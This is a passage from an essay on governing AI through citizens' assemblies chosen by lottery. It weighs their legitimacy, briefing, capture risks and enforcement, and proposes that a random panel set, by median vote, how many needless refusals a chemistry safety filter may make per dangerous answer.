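1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People discuss and revise the draft online with each other, with AI systems moderating.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly, which can approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

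The first stage is fast because the companies already reach so many people. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. But a consultation through chatbots initially leaves out everyone who doesn't use one. Landemore accepts that its legitimacy would be limited, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. This defence of a first draft is reasonable only if the later stages happen.

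She also cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than those of any society in the survey. If models like these summarised a billion people's answers, they might make them sound more alike, and more like the models' own, than they were. The companies that own the models would also have an interest in the result.

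In a later essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that an assembly could also help rivals slow down together. Each company or country might prefer a joint slowdown but fear that the others will race ahead. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. An assembly independent of companies and governments might be a more credible witness. But its members would still need technical inspectors they trusted, because they couldn't tell by themselves whether a company had secretly trained a larger model.

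Some of the groundwork exists. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that a permanent global citizens' assembly was already taking shape in March 2025, but the assembly's first subject was climate change. American experiments such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI are local.

### Could a nun and an engineer judge a laboratory?

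Both proposals depend on sortition, which means choosing decision-makers by lottery from the people they are supposed to represent. A lottery can include the train passengers because it can draw from the whole population, not just users or token holders. An obvious worry is that ordinary people won't understand the subject.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers an encouraging precedent. In 1976 the city was arguing over whether Harvard should build a laboratory to move genes from one species to another. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes the review board the city set up, which included a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards much like those leading scientists had recommended a year earlier.

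The board shows that non-specialists can reach a sensible decision on a technical safety question if they have enough time. It is weaker evidence for sortition, because the city chose the members rather than drawing lots. Observer also credits the clear rules with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. The rules may have helped, but having Harvard and MIT nearby surely did too.

A group chosen by lottery can still misrepresent the public. If 55 percent of the population prefers the strict cut-off, there is about a 13 percent chance that most members of a random group of 100 prefer the looser one. With 1,000 members the chance is below 0.1 percent, but 1,000 people can't all question the same chemist. Small minorities may also be left out, since a group that makes up 1 percent of the population has a 37 percent chance of getting no seat on a council of 100. Organisers can reserve places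 for particular groups, but somebody has to decide which ones.

Many people will also decline the invitation. Frazier's three-month briefing and two-year term would be difficult for a nurse with small children. Unless the council pays well and protects members' jobs, random invitations could still produce a council of retired people and enthusiasts.

### Who briefs the members and sets their agenda?

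Members who start with little knowledge depend on whoever teaches them. In Frazier's plan, AI experts in government and industry would write the training materials, and the government's testing centre, CAISI, would probably help compile and check them. The companies whose models the council is judging could therefore influence what it learns. CAISI may not offset this influence, because it is part of an administration that, as Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, sees faster AI development as the only way forward.

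An accurate briefing can still decide the result by what it leaves out. Members who hear only that the looser chemistry cut-off might cause one extra attack in 1,100 years, and not that it might cause one in 11 years, will probably choose it. They need both estimates, the reasons for the difference, and the right to call witnesses the organisers didn't choose.

A standards body could also test the briefing by randomly dividing 200 members into two groups and having experts with opposing views brief each group separately. If 70 percent of one group preferred the strict cut-off and only 40 percent of the other did, the briefings would almost certainly explain the difference. With groups this small, though, a gap of 10 points could easily be chance.

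Control of the agenda is just as important. A company could submit a constitution to Frazier's council after a few meetings, while poison-control nurses would need a national campaign to collect 100,000 signatures. CAISI would also check submissions for missing parts and undue risks, and it isn't clear whether a bad review would keep a submission off the list. The council would have more independence if it could reject every submission, request a new one, or add a question of its own.

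### Members whom nobody can vote out

Sortition does poorly on one of the tests for a rule-making body, because the public can't remove a member whose decisions it dislikes. Claudia Chwalisz, founder of the democracy organisation DemNext, sees this as an advantage. She argues on the podcast Denizen that people who can't seek re-election don't need campaign money and can concentrate on the public good.

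She is right that a lottery removes one route to capture, because an investment fund can't buy a seat or choose a candidate. But it can still approach members after the draw. A majority of Frazier's council is 51 people, and paying each of them $100,000 would cost $5.1 million, about half of what one developer earns in a year from the looser chemistry cut-off. The bribes would be illegal and hard to keep secret among 51 people. Promising members jobs after their two-year term would be cheaper and easier to disguise.

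Shorter terms would give lobbyists less time to influence members. A council could also publish its reasons, record every contact with companies, and bar members from working for AI developers for a few years. These rules hold members accountable for their conduct, but not for whether the public likes their decision. This lack of public accountability is tolerable if members' power is narrow and another randomly chosen group can revisit the decision, but much less so if one group of 100 controls a whole standard for years.

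### Somebody has to obey

Frazier's council would have some force because the government could withhold contracts, but Landemore's global constitution would have less. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but has gained influence over decades. Companies and countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on computer chips. But the parties that could impose those penalties are mostly the governments and companies that the constitution is supposed to restrain.

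If institutions often ignored assemblies' recommendations, later assemblies would be harder to run, because few people would give up their weekends for a report that has no effect. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online participation can produce activity without influence unless an institution commits to acting on it.

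Supporters of public participation also expect it to build trust. Rose points to Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020 as it introduced new ways for citizens to take part. Participation may have contributed, but Taiwan also elected a new government in that period, so the figures don't show how much of the rise was due to participation. Trust would also be of doubtful value if companies gained it by consulting people and then ignoring them.

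The planned standards body of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could avoid that if its charter required it to adopt a randomly chosen group's decisions on a narrow set of questions and let an outside arbitrator enforce the requirement. If the founders could delete that clause on their own, as Bittensor's developers removed the Senate's vote, it would be worth little more than Facebook's promise.

### Which decisions suit a random sample?

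Xiyue (2026) argues in a forum post, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, that a citizens' assembly is well suited to discussing what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing whether an institution acted legitimately. It shouldn't try to diagnose a technical failure, which calls for speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. Officials have to act in an emergency, but an assembly can set limits on their powers beforehand.

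For the chemistry rule, the most suitable decision for the public to make is the value of w, the number of needless refusals that are together as bad as one dangerous answer. An opinion poll can't determine that value. In one poll Austin cites, 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but that result is no help in deciding whether w should be 200 or 2,000.

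Suppose 101 randomly chosen people hear from chemists, nurses, farmers and developers over several weekends. Each then privately writes down a value for w, and the standards body uses the median.

Numbers below 267 favour the looser cut-off, numbers above 1,500 favour the strict one, and numbers in between favour the middle setting. If 30 people write a number in the lowest range, 46 in the middle and 25 in the highest, the median is the 51st number, which falls in the middle range, so the body adopts the middle setting. A developer who wanted the looser cut-off would have to persuade or bribe at least 21 people to lower their numbers below 267. One person could change an average by writing a million, but would hardly move the median. Members also gain nothing by exaggerating. If the median is 600, someone who prefers 1,000 can't raise it by writing 10,000.

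The same group could also choose the fallback setting for an emergency vote that misses its quorum. A year later, a newly drawn group could compare the filter's refusals and known failures with what the first group expected. A new group would be better than the old one, whose members might want to defend their decision.

The experts would still test the filter, but they would have to report refusals by language and by type of user, so that the average doesn't hide the results for the Bengali speakers. Delegates could question the experts in front of the group. Small groups that a lottery is likely to miss, such as blind users, could send witnesses and require a written answer to their objections.

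Ana would no longer cast her investors' votes on the cut-off, but she could tell the 101 members what happens at a poison-control centre when the filter refuses a nurse's question. They could ask her about the 25 extra dangerous answers, which she never sees.
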